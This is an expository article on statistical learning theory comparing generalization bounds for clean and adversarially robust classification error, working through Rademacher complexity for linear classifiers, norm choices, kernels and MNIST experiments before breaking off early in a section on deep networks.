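# Generalization bounds for clean and robust error: whether one complexity measure and one kernel can serve both

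## Clean error, robust error and what a generalization bound says about each

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Most classifiers today learn that function from labelled examples and are usually judged by how many mistakes they make on fresh examples of the same kind. A change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, given with high confidence, and counting mistakes on unaltered examples does not detect this. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues first observed them in image classification, as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett recount in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018), and other researchers have since seen them in other kinds of data. A classifier can therefore also be judged by its share of mistakes when an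 adversary may shift each input slightly before the classifier receives it.

Statistical learning theory studies when good performance on training examples carries over to new ones. In its well-developed account of clean error, the complexity of the model and the number of training examples determine how far training performance can differ from performance on new examples. Since about 2018, researchers have been working out how much of that account also applies to robust error.

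### Two errors and the difference between them

Let x be an input with d numerical coordinates, such as pixel values, and let y be its label, −1 or +1. Pairs (x, y) come from an unknown distribution. A model f produces a score f(x), the sign of the score is the predicted label, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) between 0 and 1 measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The clean error is the expected loss on unaltered inputs:

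R(f; 0) = E ℓ(f(x), y)

For the robust error, fix a norm (a way of measuring length) and a perturbation radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for example, the adversary may move every pixel by up to ε. The robust error is the expected loss at the worst point within reach:

R(f; ε) = E max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The adversary changes the input but not the label. When ε = 0, R(f; ε) is the clean error. The adversary can always leave x unchanged, so R(f; ε) ≥ R(f; 0) for every model. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) prove more generally that giving the adversary a larger set of allowed moves never lowers any classifier's error.

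Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, named the difference between the two the boundary error:

B(f; ε) = R(f; ε) − R(f; 0)

With the 0-1 loss, the gap between robust and clean error is the share of inputs that f classifies correctly but would misclassify under some allowed perturbation. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, interpret this gap as the probability that an input lies on or near the decision boundary, the surface where the model's prediction changes.

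The boundary error can be as large as 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating true labels. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has clean error 0. But every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the adversary can flip every answer, and the robust error is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, and no perturbation changes its answer, so its clean and robust errors are both 1/2. The example is artificial in one respect, because the adversary moves inputs across a real change of label, whereas researchers usually study small perturbations because they leave the correct label unchanged.

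### Training error, test error and the gap

Nobody can compute either error exactly, because the distribution is unknown. A learner has n training examples and can average over those:

Rₙ(f; 0) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Rₙ(f; ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

Ordinary training minimizes the clean average, while adversarial training minimizes the worst-case average. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, minimizes a clean loss plus a penalty for the boundary error. The penalty compares the score at x′ with the score at x instead of with the label.

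The generalization gap is test error minus training error of the same kind, which is R(f; 0) − Rₙ(f; 0) for clean error and R(f; ε) − Rₙ(f; ε) for robust error. In practice the robust gap can be very wide. Yin and colleagues cite a residual network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes. Under attack, it classified about 96% of the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. This gap of 49 points is far larger than the gap for the same kind of network on clean images.

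A model with a small gap can still have a high error. The always-positive classifier in the striped example has almost no gap but is wrong half the time, while a model with 0% training error and 10% test error has a gap of 10 points and is much better. An upper bound is less informative than either the error or the gap because it only limits how large the gap could be, and the gap can be tiny even when the bound is high. A larger bound for robust error than for clean error therefore means a weaker guarantee, but showing that the gap itself is larger takes a further argument.

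### Rademacher complexity and the two bounds

The standard tool for bounding the gap measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Attach a fair coin flip σᵢ, worth +1 or −1, to each training example zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). For a class G of functions with values between 0 and 1, the (empirical) Rademacher complexity is

Rad(G) = E max { (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) : g in G }

where the expectation runs over the coin flips. The flips carry no information, so a high value means the class is rich enough to line up with anything. A class containing a single function has complexity 0, because the flips average out. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the n examples has complexity 1/2: whatever the flips, some member equals 1 exactly where the flip came up +1, which happens half the time.

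The theorem goes back to Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. In the form that Yin and colleagues use, with losses between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, for every g in G at once:

(true mean of g) ≤ (training average of g) + 2 Rad(G) + 3√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

Worrell's Oxford lecture notes, *Rademacher Complexity*, give the whole proof in two pages. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of many independent variables, keeps that gap close to its average. To bound the average, the proof introduces a second sample of n examples to stand in for the true distribution. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping their i-th members according to a coin toss doesn't change the average. The swaps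 introduce the random signs, and separating the two samples again gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity. A final application of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the complexity averaged over all possible samples with the complexity on the observed sample.

At no point does the proof depend on what the functions in G are. They only need values between 0 and 1. So take a class F of models and form two classes of losses from it: G(0), which contains the clean loss of each f in F, and G(ε), which contains the worst-case loss of each f. If the clean loss lies between 0 and 1, so does its maximum over a ball. The theorem then applies twice:

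R(f; 0) ≤ Rₙ(f; 0) + 2 Rad(G(0)) + 3√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

R(f; ε) ≤ Rₙ(f; ε) + 2 Rad(G(ε)) + 3√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

Rad(G(ε)) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Cullina and colleagues do the same thing in another way, by building the adversary into the classifier. They replace f with a "corrupted" version that gives f's answer at x if f is constant on the whole ball around x, and otherwise outputs a third value that always counts as wrong. The robust error of f equals the clean error of the corrupted version, so the ordinary theory applies.

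Each of the two inequalities can fail with probability δ, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 2δ. Giving each a failure probability of δ/2 makes both hold with confidence 1 − δ and changes the 2/δ inside the logarithm to 4/δ. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this raises the last term only from 4.1 to 4.4 percentage points. A clean bound and a robust bound can therefore always be stated together, for any class and any radius, but they may not be informative. If either complexity equals 1/2, the corresponding bound exceeds 1 and rules out no error rate.

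Papers use different conventions, so their raw constants are hard to compare. Bartlett and Mendelson put 2/n where the formula above has 1/n, and take an absolute value. For losses of at most 1, the last term in *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025), which concerns transformers, is 4√(2 log(4/δ)/n), or almost 12 points at the same n and δ. A fair comparison of clean and robust bounds uses one convention for both and compares their complexities.

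Yin and colleagues point to a matching lower bound, by which the largest generalization gap in a class is also at least its Rademacher complexity, up to constant factors. The measure is therefore tight for the worst model in the class, but the model that training picks may generalize far better.

### What a bound on one error implies about the other

Worst-case loss is never below clean loss, so any upper bound on the robust error is also an upper bound on the clean error. As a bound on clean error, it is usually loose by at least the boundary error. The CIFAR-10 network above has a robust test error of at least about 53%, so no valid robust bound could guarantee a clean error below 53%, however well the network does on ordinary images.

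In the other direction there is no implication at all. The striped classifier has clean error 0, which is better than any clean bound could promise, and its robust error is 1. Getting from clean to robust requires some control of the boundary error, and the most common source of control is a limit on how fast f can change. Call f L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, work with the squared loss (f(x) − y)², with scores and labels between −1 and 1, and show that

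Rₙ(f; ε) ≤ (√Rₙ(f; 0) + Lε)²

Moving the input by ε moves the score by at most Lε, so the distance between score and label grows by at most Lε on each example. The same argument applies to the expected loss. If the clean loss is 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, the robust loss is at most 0.09. If Lε = 1, the limit is 1.44, which is higher than the loss of a model that always outputs 0. The limit on robust loss therefore depends on L, which a clean bound does not have to include.

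It is tempting to conclude that the robust gap must exceed the clean gap because the robust error exceeds the clean error. That does not follow. Writing Bₙ for the boundary error on the training set, the definitions give

R(f; ε) − Rₙ(f; ε) = (R(f; 0) − Rₙ(f; 0)) + (B(f; ε) − Bₙ(f; ε))

so the robust gap is the smaller one whenever the boundary error is lower on test data than on training data. Suppose a model makes no clean mistakes in training and 10% in testing, while its robust error goes from 30% to 35%. The robust error is higher throughout, and the robust gap is half the clean gap.

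The complexities have no fixed order either. If every model in a class is so irregular that both labels occur within ε of every input, then every model has worst-case loss 1 everywhere. G(ε) then contains a single function and has complexity 0, even if the models can fit any labels on the training points and the clean complexity is 1/2. If instead the models all classify every training point correctly but differ freely at some point within ε of each one, the clean complexity is 0 and the adversarial complexity is 1/2. Nobody would train either class, but they show that any general ordering has to come from the structure of the class.

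Cullina and colleagues established the corresponding fact for the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points on which a class can realize every pattern of labels. They define an adversarial VC dimension from the corrupted classifiers and construct cases where it is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, both equal d + 1 for any adversary with a bounded norm budget. Yin and colleagues find that the Rademacher complexity of norm-limited linear classifiers does change under attack. They explain the contrast with the VC dimension by noting that the VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters, while Rademacher complexity depends on the size of the weights and of the data. Whether clean and robust error share a complexity measure therefore depends in part on the measure chosen.

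The two complexities stay close for Lipschitz functions. More and colleagues consider the class of all L-Lipschitz functions with scores between −1 and 1. For each f, they define an upper and a lower envelope, which are the highest and lowest scores of f within ε of x. The worst-case squared loss of f is the larger of the clean losses of its two envelopes, and both envelopes are also L-Lipschitz. Taking the larger of two functions from a class at most doubles the complexity, so Rad(G(ε)) ≤ 2 Rad(G(0)) at any radius. The argument requires the class to contain the envelopes of its own members, and a set of neural networks with one fixed architecture generally doesn't.

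In the same paper, More and colleagues show that overfitting noisy labels on clean data also implies a robust gap, as long as the function is smooth relative to ε. When labels are noisy, no model's expected squared loss can fall below the noise level σ². If σ² = 0.25 and a model has a clean training loss of 0.01, its clean gap is at least 0.24. With Lε = 0.1, its robust training loss is at most 0.04, so its robust gap is at least 0.21.

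### A model fixed in advance

Suppose someone tests a finished model on n = 10,000 fresh examples, recording 1 for each example the model gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right. Hoeffding's inequality, which Worrell derives from McDiarmid's by taking the function to be a plain average, implies that the observed share of mistakes differs from the true error by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(log 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about ±1.4 percentage points.

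For the robust error, record 1 if any point within ε of the example makes the model wrong, and 0 otherwise. This is again a list of 10,000 independent zeros and ones, and the margin is again ±1.4 points. The dimension d, the radius ε and the architecture play no part. (For both margins to hold together at 95%, they widen to about 1.5 points.)

Robust error is no harder to estimate than clean error if the model is fixed and we can check the ball around each example. The bound needs a complexity term because training chooses the model using the same examples on which its error is then measured. If a thousand classifiers guess at random on 100 examples, each will get about 50 right, but the best will typically get about 65, purely by selection. The Rademacher term accounts for this effect. If it is larger in the robust bound than in the clean bound, the difference reflects how much more easily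 training can find a model that looks robust on the training set by luck.

Finding the worst point in each ball is a hard optimization problem for a deep network, so practitioners instead run an attack, which searches for a point within ε that raises the loss, usually by repeated gradient steps. The point it finds is no worse than the true worst point, so the measured error is a lower estimate of the robust error. The ±1.4-point interval then surrounds the attack's success rate, and the robust error may lie well above that interval. Certified methods instead compute upper bounds on the worst-case loss. Yin and colleagues describe two families that do this by relaxing the search to an easier optimization problem. The true worst-case loss lies between the certified upper bound and the loss found by the attack.

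A robust gap measured with an attack can be too large or too small, because the attack underestimates robust error on both the training and test images. If the attack misses more weak points on the training images, as it might when the model was trained against the same attack, the measured gap overstates the true one. The 49-point gap measured on CIFAR-10 is strong evidence that the true gap is wide, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

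### Kernels and the functions they make simple

The bounds need a class of models with computable complexity, and kernel methods provide one. A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, z) that measures the similarity of two inputs. For any finite set of inputs, the matrix of values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) must have no negative eigenvalues. Every kernel is an inner product of features, K(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩, where Φ maps inputs into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / (2s²)), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s.

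The reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, is the collection of functions that the kernel can represent: weighted sums f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) and their limits. It comes with an inner product under which ⟨f, K(·, x)⟩ = f(x), the reproducing property, and with a norm that for such a sum satisfies

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A function with a small norm counts as simple under this kernel, but another kernel may give the same function a large norm or have a function space that doesn't contain it. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes choosing a kernel as a way of building a prior assumption about the unknown function into the method.

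For the class of functions with ‖f‖ ≤ W, the reproducing property turns the sum in the Rademacher complexity into a single inner product, and the f that maximizes it points in the same direction as Σᵢ σᵢ K(·, xᵢ). Bartlett and Mendelson's calculation, in the 1/n convention, then gives a complexity of at most (W/n) √(Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ)). If K(x, x) = 1, as for the Gaussian kernel, this bound is W/√n, which is 0.1 when n = 10,000 and W = 10. The bound depends on the kernel only through its values at the training points. The worst-case loss also depends on the value of f at nearby points x′, and a kernel that gives a small bound can still admit functions that change quickly from x to x′.

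### Three ways for robust error to be harder

"Robust generalization is harder" can be a claim about complexity terms, sample sizes or kernels, and evidence for one claim often has little bearing on the others.

Applied to complexity terms, the claim is that Rad(G(ε)) exceeds Rad(G(0)) for the same class of models, which can be checked by calculating both for that class. Yin and colleagues find that for linear classifiers the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the clean complexity. The matter is less settled for deep networks. Chu (2026) argues in *Concave Certificates* that earlier bounds overstate the difference because they grow with depth, width and the diameter of the data, even though the sensitivity of the loss to perturbation need not.

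A claim about sample sizes is stronger. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a stated error, and showing that it is higher for robust error requires a proof that no method succeeds with fewer examples. Even a large upper bound on the gap doesn't prove this. Equal upper bounds also don't show that the two sample complexities are equal. The VC result for linear classifiers gives the same guarantee across all distributions, with or without an adversary, but a particular distribution can still require very different numbers of examples for clean and robust error.

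In kernel methods, the choice of kernel determines the class of models. The kernel with the lowest clean error at a given sample size n may differ from the one with the lowest robust error, even if, for each kernel, the clean and robust bounds shrink at the same rate as n grows.

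## Linear classifiers: both complexities worked out

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. For this class, there is a formula for the adversary's best attack, so we can calculate the clean and adversarial complexities up to a factor of two.

### The worst-case margin

The margin of w on an example (x, y) is y⟨w, x⟩. It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size measures how far the score is from changing sign. In an ℓ∞ attack, moving coordinate j by δⱼ changes the margin by y wⱼ δⱼ, so the most damaging move is a full step of ε against the sign of y wⱼ, which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. The adversary can make all d of these moves at once, and adding them up gives

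min { y⟨w, x′⟩ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε } = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ = Σⱼ |wⱼ| is the ℓ1 norm. Take weights (3, −1), input (1, 1) and label +1, so that the clean margin is 2. With ε = 0.25 the adversary moves the input to (0.75, 1.25) and the margin falls to 1, which is 2 − 0.25 × 4.

The reduction ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example, so a linear classifier's boundary error is the share of inputs whose clean margin lies between 0 and ε‖w‖₁.

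Yin and colleagues consider losses that depend only on the margin, never increase as the margin grows, and change at a rate of at most L. One such loss is the ramp loss, which equals 1 for margins of 0 or less and falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen threshold γ, so that L = 1/γ. Because a lower margin never means a lower loss, the worst-case loss is simply the loss at the worst-case margin. A standard result, the contraction inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand, then allows us to work with margins instead of losses. Write M(0) for the class of clean margins and M(ε) for the class of worst-case margins, over all w in the class. Then

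Rad(G(0)) ≤ L · Rad(M(0)) and Rad(G(ε)) ≤ L · Rad(M(ε))

These inequalities hold in only one direction, so a lower bound on Rad(M(ε)) applies to the complexity of the margins but not to that of the losses, which can be smaller. For instance, if every worst-case margin on the sample is negative, the ramp loss is always 1 and its complexity is 0.

### The theorem and its proof

Limit the weights by ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Yin and colleagues state that, for some constant c between 0 and 1 that depends on nothing else,

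Rad(M(ε)) ≤ Rad(M(0)) + εW d^(1/q)/√n

Rad(M(ε)) ≥ max { Rad(M(0)), c εW d^(1/q)/√n }

For the proof, collect the coin flips into two sums, u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and s = Σᵢ σᵢ. The clean complexity is

Rad(M(0)) = (1/n) E max { ⟨w, u⟩ : ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W } = (W/n) E‖u‖_q

because the largest inner product of u with a vector of ℓp norm W is W‖u‖_q. When p = 2 and every input has ℓ2 norm at most R, this is at most WR/√n, the kernel bound of the previous section with K(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩. The dimension d doesn't appear.

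For the worst-case margins, each σᵢ also multiplies −ε‖w‖₁, so

(A) Rad(M(ε)) = (1/n) E max { ⟨w, u⟩ − εs‖w‖₁ }

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so we can treat the two parts separately. The ⟨w, u⟩ part gives back the clean complexity. In the other part, the best choice when s is positive is w = 0, and when s is negative it is the w with the largest ℓ1 norm in the class. That largest norm is W d^(1/q), which w attains by spreading its weight equally over all d coordinates. By symmetry, the expected size of the negative part of s is E|s|/2. The adversary therefore adds at most

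T = εW d^(1/q) · E|s| / (2n)

and since E|s| ≤ √n, T is at most εW d^(1/q)/(2√n). This is half the extra term in the theorem as stated; a cruder use of the triangle inequality cost Yin and colleagues the factor of two.

The lower bound uses two symmetries. Flipping every coin turns u and s into −u and −s without changing their joint distribution, so

(B) Rad(M(ε)) = (1/n) E max { −⟨w, u⟩ + εs‖w‖₁ }

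The class also contains −w whenever it contains w, and swapping them gives

(C) Rad(M(ε)) = (1/n) E max { ⟨w, u⟩ + εs‖w‖₁ }

The average of two maxima is at least the maximum of the average. Averaging (A) and (C) cancels the terms in s and leaves the clean complexity. Averaging (B) and (C) cancels the terms in u and leaves T. So Rad(M(ε)) is at least the clean complexity and at least T. Khintchine's inequality, E|s| ≥ √(n/2), then gives c = 1/(2√2), or about 0.35.

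This version of the lower bound comes from *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020). It is safer to rely on than the original, whose proof uses an equality that fails when some coordinate of u is smaller than εs in absolute value, because the best weight on that coordinate is then zero. The theorem still holds with the smaller constant.

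Put together, the two halves say that

max { Rad(M(0)), T } ≤ Rad(M(ε)) ≤ Rad(M(0)) + T

and the two ends never differ by more than a factor of two. T involves no data at all. The adversary subtracts the same amount from every margin, so the only new freedom in the class is a constant shift whose size depends on w. A constant can line up with n coin flips only through their sum, which is typically of size √n, and dividing by n makes this a 1/√n effect. The dimension enters through the largest shift the class allows.

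### How much more data

To turn complexities into sample sizes, take p = 2, W = 1 and the ramp loss with γ = 1, and ignore the term of the bound that contains log(2/δ), which is the same for both errors. The complexity part of the clean bound is then 2R/√n, and the complexity part of the robust bound is 2(R + ε√d)/√n with the extra term as published. Bringing both to the same level takes

(1 + ε√d/R)²

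times as many examples for the robust bound. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 coordinates. If each lies between 0 and 1 and the adversary may change it by ε = 8/255, then ε√d is about 1.74. The table gives the n at which the complexity part falls to 0.1, for two assumed values of the typical input norm R.

| Input norm R | Clean bound | Robust bound, extra term εW√d/√n | Robust bound, extra term εW√d/(2√n) |
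|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 313,600 | 353,800 (13% more) | 333,400 (6% more) |
| 1 | 400 | 3,000 (7.5 times) | 1,400 (3.5 times) |

A norm of 28 corresponds to a root-mean-square pixel value of about one half, which is plausible for ordinary photographs. At that norm, the adversary makes little difference to the bound. Subtracting the average image from every input would shrink R without weakening the adversary. If it halved R to 14, the 13% would rise to 26%.

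The row for norm 1 shrinks the inputs but keeps ε fixed, so it does not describe the same images in other units. Rescaling the images would also rescale ε and leave the ratio at 13%. If an input of norm 1 is spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, each coordinate is about 0.018. This is less than ε = 0.031, so the adversary can turn every such image into a blank one, and no classifier, linear or otherwise, can be robustly right about images of both classes. A problem with R = 1 and this ε is worth studying only if the inputs concentrate their norm in a few coordinates.

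So the √d in the theorem matters only relative to R, the norm of the inputs. Since R equals √d times the root-mean-square coordinate, d cancels in ε√d/R, leaving ε divided by that root-mean-square value. Quadrupling the number of pixels in a photograph at the same brightness doubles both √d and the norm, so the ratio is unchanged. The dimension factor makes the bound worse when d grows but the norm of the inputs does not, for example when most coordinates are zero but the adversary may alter all of them.

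Both rows compare upper bounds. With R = 28, the clean complexity is at least about 19.8/√n and T is at most 0.87/√n, so the lower bound on the adversarial complexity equals the clean complexity. The theorem is compatible with any increase in the data requirement from nothing to a few per cent. Even with R = 1, the lower bound does not prove that the adversarial complexity is larger than the clean complexity. It does prove that the adversarial complexity eventually grows with d if ε, W and the input norm stay fixed, because T then exceeds any clean complexity once d is large enough.

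### Why an ℓ1 limit removes the dimension

When p = 1, q is infinite and d^(1/q) = 1, so the extra term is at most εW/(2√n) in any dimension. The adversary's gain is ε‖w‖₁, which a limit on ‖w‖₁ caps directly. A limit on the ℓ2 norm permits an ℓ1 norm up to √d times as large.

Under an ℓ1 limit, the clean complexity depends on d only through a logarithm. Awasthi and colleagues give an upper bound of W√(2 log(2d)/n) times the largest root-mean-square value of any single coordinate across the sample. For d = 3,072 and pixels with a root-mean-square value of one half, this bound is about 2.1 W/√n. The adversary adds at most 0.016 W/√n, less than 1% of that, and both terms are proportional to the same W.

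The saving depends on the weights the problem needs, because W now bounds the ℓ1 norm instead of the ℓ2 norm. Suppose a good classifier has ℓ2 norm 1 and puts equal weight on k pixels, so that its ℓ1 norm is √k. The smallest ℓ2 class containing it has W = 1 and, with R = 28, an adversarial complexity of at most 28.9/√n. The smallest ℓ1 class containing it has W = √k. For k = 25, the ℓ1 bound is 10.6/√n. If the classifier needs all 3,072 pixels, the dimension factor reappears in W, which rises to 55, and the bound is about 118/√n, roughly four times the ℓ2 bound. Under these assumptions, the ℓ1 class has the better guarantee when k is below about 184, or 6% of the pixels.

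### Other attacks

The same proof works when some other norm limits the perturbation. If the adversary may move x by ε in ℓr norm, it lowers every margin by ε times the dual norm of w, ‖w‖ᵣ*, where 1/r + 1/r* = 1. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the factor d^(1/q) then becomes

max { d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1 }

in both the upper and the lower bound, with the constants 1/2 and 1/(2√2) derived above. For r = ∞ this is the result for ℓ∞ attacks. For an ℓ2 attack on a classifier with an ℓ2 limit the exponent is 0 and the dimension disappears. An ℓ2 radius of 1 against inputs of norm 28 would raise the data requirement by at most 3.6%. For an ℓ1 attack no choice of p brings in the dimension. From the formula Awasthi and colleagues derive a recommendation: limit the weights in an ℓp norm with p between 1 and r*. For ℓ∞ attacks that leaves only p = 1.

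They also tighten the clean bound for p between 1 and 2. The usual bound takes the ℓq norm of each example and then combines the examples, while theirs measures each feature across the examples and then combines the features. For four examples in four dimensions, each with a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the usual measure gives 2 and theirs gives 4^(1/q), which is 1.41 for q = 4. The two bounds agree at p = 2, so the figures in the table do not change.

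At about the same time as the ℓ∞ theorem appeared, Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reached an upper bound for attacks in any ℓp norm. Their method replaces the classifier with a transformed function whose ordinary loss equals the worst-case loss of the original, which for linear classifiers is the margin calculation above. They limit the weights twice, by M₂ in ℓ2 norm and by M* in the norm dual to the attack, and obtain

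Rad(M(ε)) ≤ M₂R/√n + εM*/(2√n)

The extra term is already the sharper one, with the factor of one half. They prove no lower bound.

The two groups used nearly the same algebra but drew conclusions that sound opposed. Khim and Loh observe that the adversary only adds another term of order 1/√n, and conclude that perturbations have a limited effect on generalization. Yin and colleagues stress a dependence on dimension that no analysis can remove unless p = 1. They disagree about what counts as a constant. Khim and Loh treat M* as a fixed number, but under an ℓ∞ attack it limits the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and for weights spread over all coordinates it is √d times M₂. Khim and Loh's conclusion fits better for photographs of norm 28, since even the full factor of √d adds only a few per cent.

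The results for more than two classes are less complete. For K classes, Yin and colleagues prove an upper bound whose adversarial term contains d^(1/q) and an additional √K, but they don't prove a matching lower bound. In Khim and Loh's multi-class bound, the number of classes multiplies both the clean and the adversarial term, so their ratio is the same as for two classes.

### The MNIST experiments

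Yin and colleagues tested two predictions on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel (28 × 28) images of handwritten digits. They adversarially trained ten-class linear classifiers on only 1,000 randomly drawn images to make the generalization gap easy to see. They computed the adversarial examples with a formula instead of searching for them with an attack.

In one experiment they added a penalty λ‖W‖₁, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. They trained 10 times for each combination of ε and λ, each time on a fresh sample of 1,000 images. The robust gap shrank as λ grew, which agrees with the theory. But this is weak evidence that the penalty makes a better classifier, because a large enough λ closes the gap by driving every weight to zero.

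In the other experiment, they set λ = 0 and varied the dimension. They made a 196-pixel version by merging each 2 × 2 patch into one pixel whose value is the square root of the sum of the four squared values. They made a 3,136-pixel version by replacing each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. Each image has the same ℓ2 norm in the original and both new versions. The robust gap increased with the dimension.

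The theorem requires a fixed norm, so pixel values shrink as their number grows, while ε stays the same. In the expanded images, the four pixels of a patch are equal, so replacing their weights with the average changes no clean score and never increases ‖w‖₁. The best classifiers can therefore use one weight per patch. If that weight is v/2 on each of the four pixels, the patch contributes 4 · (v/2) · (a/2) = va to the score, as an original pixel with weight v would, but it contributes 2|v| to the ℓ1 norm. The worst-case margin therefore equals that of the original images with radius 2ε. Going from 784 to 3,136 pixels in this way is equivalent to doubling the perturbation radius, and a wider gap under a stronger attack would not be surprising in any dimension. The experiment supports the formula but gives no reason to expect a wider gap from sharper photographs.

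### Which norm to penalize

In practice, a learner usually adds a penalty on the size of w to the training loss rather than fixing W in advance, and the bounds suggest which norm to penalize. For the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − margin}, Khim and Loh show that the worst-case loss already includes such a penalty implicitly. The worst-case training loss is at most the clean training loss plus ε‖w‖ᵣ* times the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is below 1. When a good robust classifier exists, most examples add nothing to this second term, so penalizing the dual norm on every example is too cautious. Minimizing the worst-case hinge loss directly is also a convex problem that standard methods can solve without running any attack.

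Vilucchio and colleagues extend the analysis to adversaries that can perturb the input further in some directions than in others. The adversary chooses a perturbation δ subject to a limit on √(δᵀAδ), and the learner penalizes wᵀBw, where A and B have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λⱼ and αⱼ respectively. The adversarial term in their bound is proportional to the largest value of 1/√(λⱼαⱼ). A small λⱼ lets the adversary push far in direction j, and a large αⱼ counters this by heavily penalizing weights in that direction. This suggests B = A⁻¹, the dual of the adversary's norm. The choice of B also changes the clean term, so the bound alone does not show that this penalty is best. In simulations with two blocks of features and 1,000 dimensions in total, the dual penalty gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage over the alternatives grew with ε.

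Vilucchio and colleagues calculate the typical errors, rather than bounding the worst case, for one family of problems. Inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates, a hidden linear rule produces the labels, and n and d both grow without limit at a fixed ratio n/d. Without label noise, the clean error of the trained classifier is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the learned and the true weights. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the adversary can flip the answer for any input within ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ of the decision boundary, so the boundary error depends on this distance as well as on θ. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 when a single weight is non-zero and √d when all are equal. An ℓ1 penalty lowers the ratio by concentrating the weights.

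They compare ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties under an ℓ∞ attack, each with its best coefficient. When data are scarce (small n/d), the ℓ1 penalty gives the lowest robust error, entirely because its boundary error is lower. As n/d approaches 0, the clean error approaches 1/2 for every penalty, because there is almost nothing to learn from. The boundary error approaches 0 under the ℓ1 penalty but stays positive under the others, so under attack the ℓ1 classifier does only as well as random guessing, and the others do worse.

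At n = d they also varied the order p of the penalty continuously. For Gaussian data without an adversary, they expected p = 2 to do best. As ε increased, the best order moved smoothly from 2 to 1, so over a range of radii a value strictly between them gave the lowest robust error. The recommendation to use p = 1 against ℓ∞ attacks is therefore right in direction but too strong for small ε. It comes from comparing classes with the same W, but at a small radius the weights that an ℓ1 penalty suppresses can reduce clean error by more than they increase boundary error.

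## Deep networks: do the two bounds have the same form?

For a linear classifier, the adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, and this formula made both complexities easy to calculate. A deep network has no such formula. It passes the input through D layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of weights Wᵢ. Between layers, it applies a simple function φ to every coordinate:

f(x) = W_D φ(W_{D−1} φ( ⋯ φ(W₁x)))

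φ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The worst point near x depends on all D matrices at once. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that two groups, Khim and Loh, and Yin and colleagues, left the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks as an open problem in 2018. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) have since proved an upper bound, in *Bridging the Gap*, with the same form as a well-known clean bound. The two formulas differ only in the norm of the inputs, but the clean and robust gaps measured on real networks differ a great deal.

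### Why the clean proof breaks

Many clean bounds for networks rest on counting functions. A cover of a class at distance τ is a finite list of functions such that every member of the class is within τ of some function on the list. Distance here is the root-mean-square difference over the training examples. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the list has N entries, then

Rad(G) ≤ τ + √(2 ln N / n)

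A refinement called Dudley's integral combines the lists for all distances τ and usually gives a better bound.

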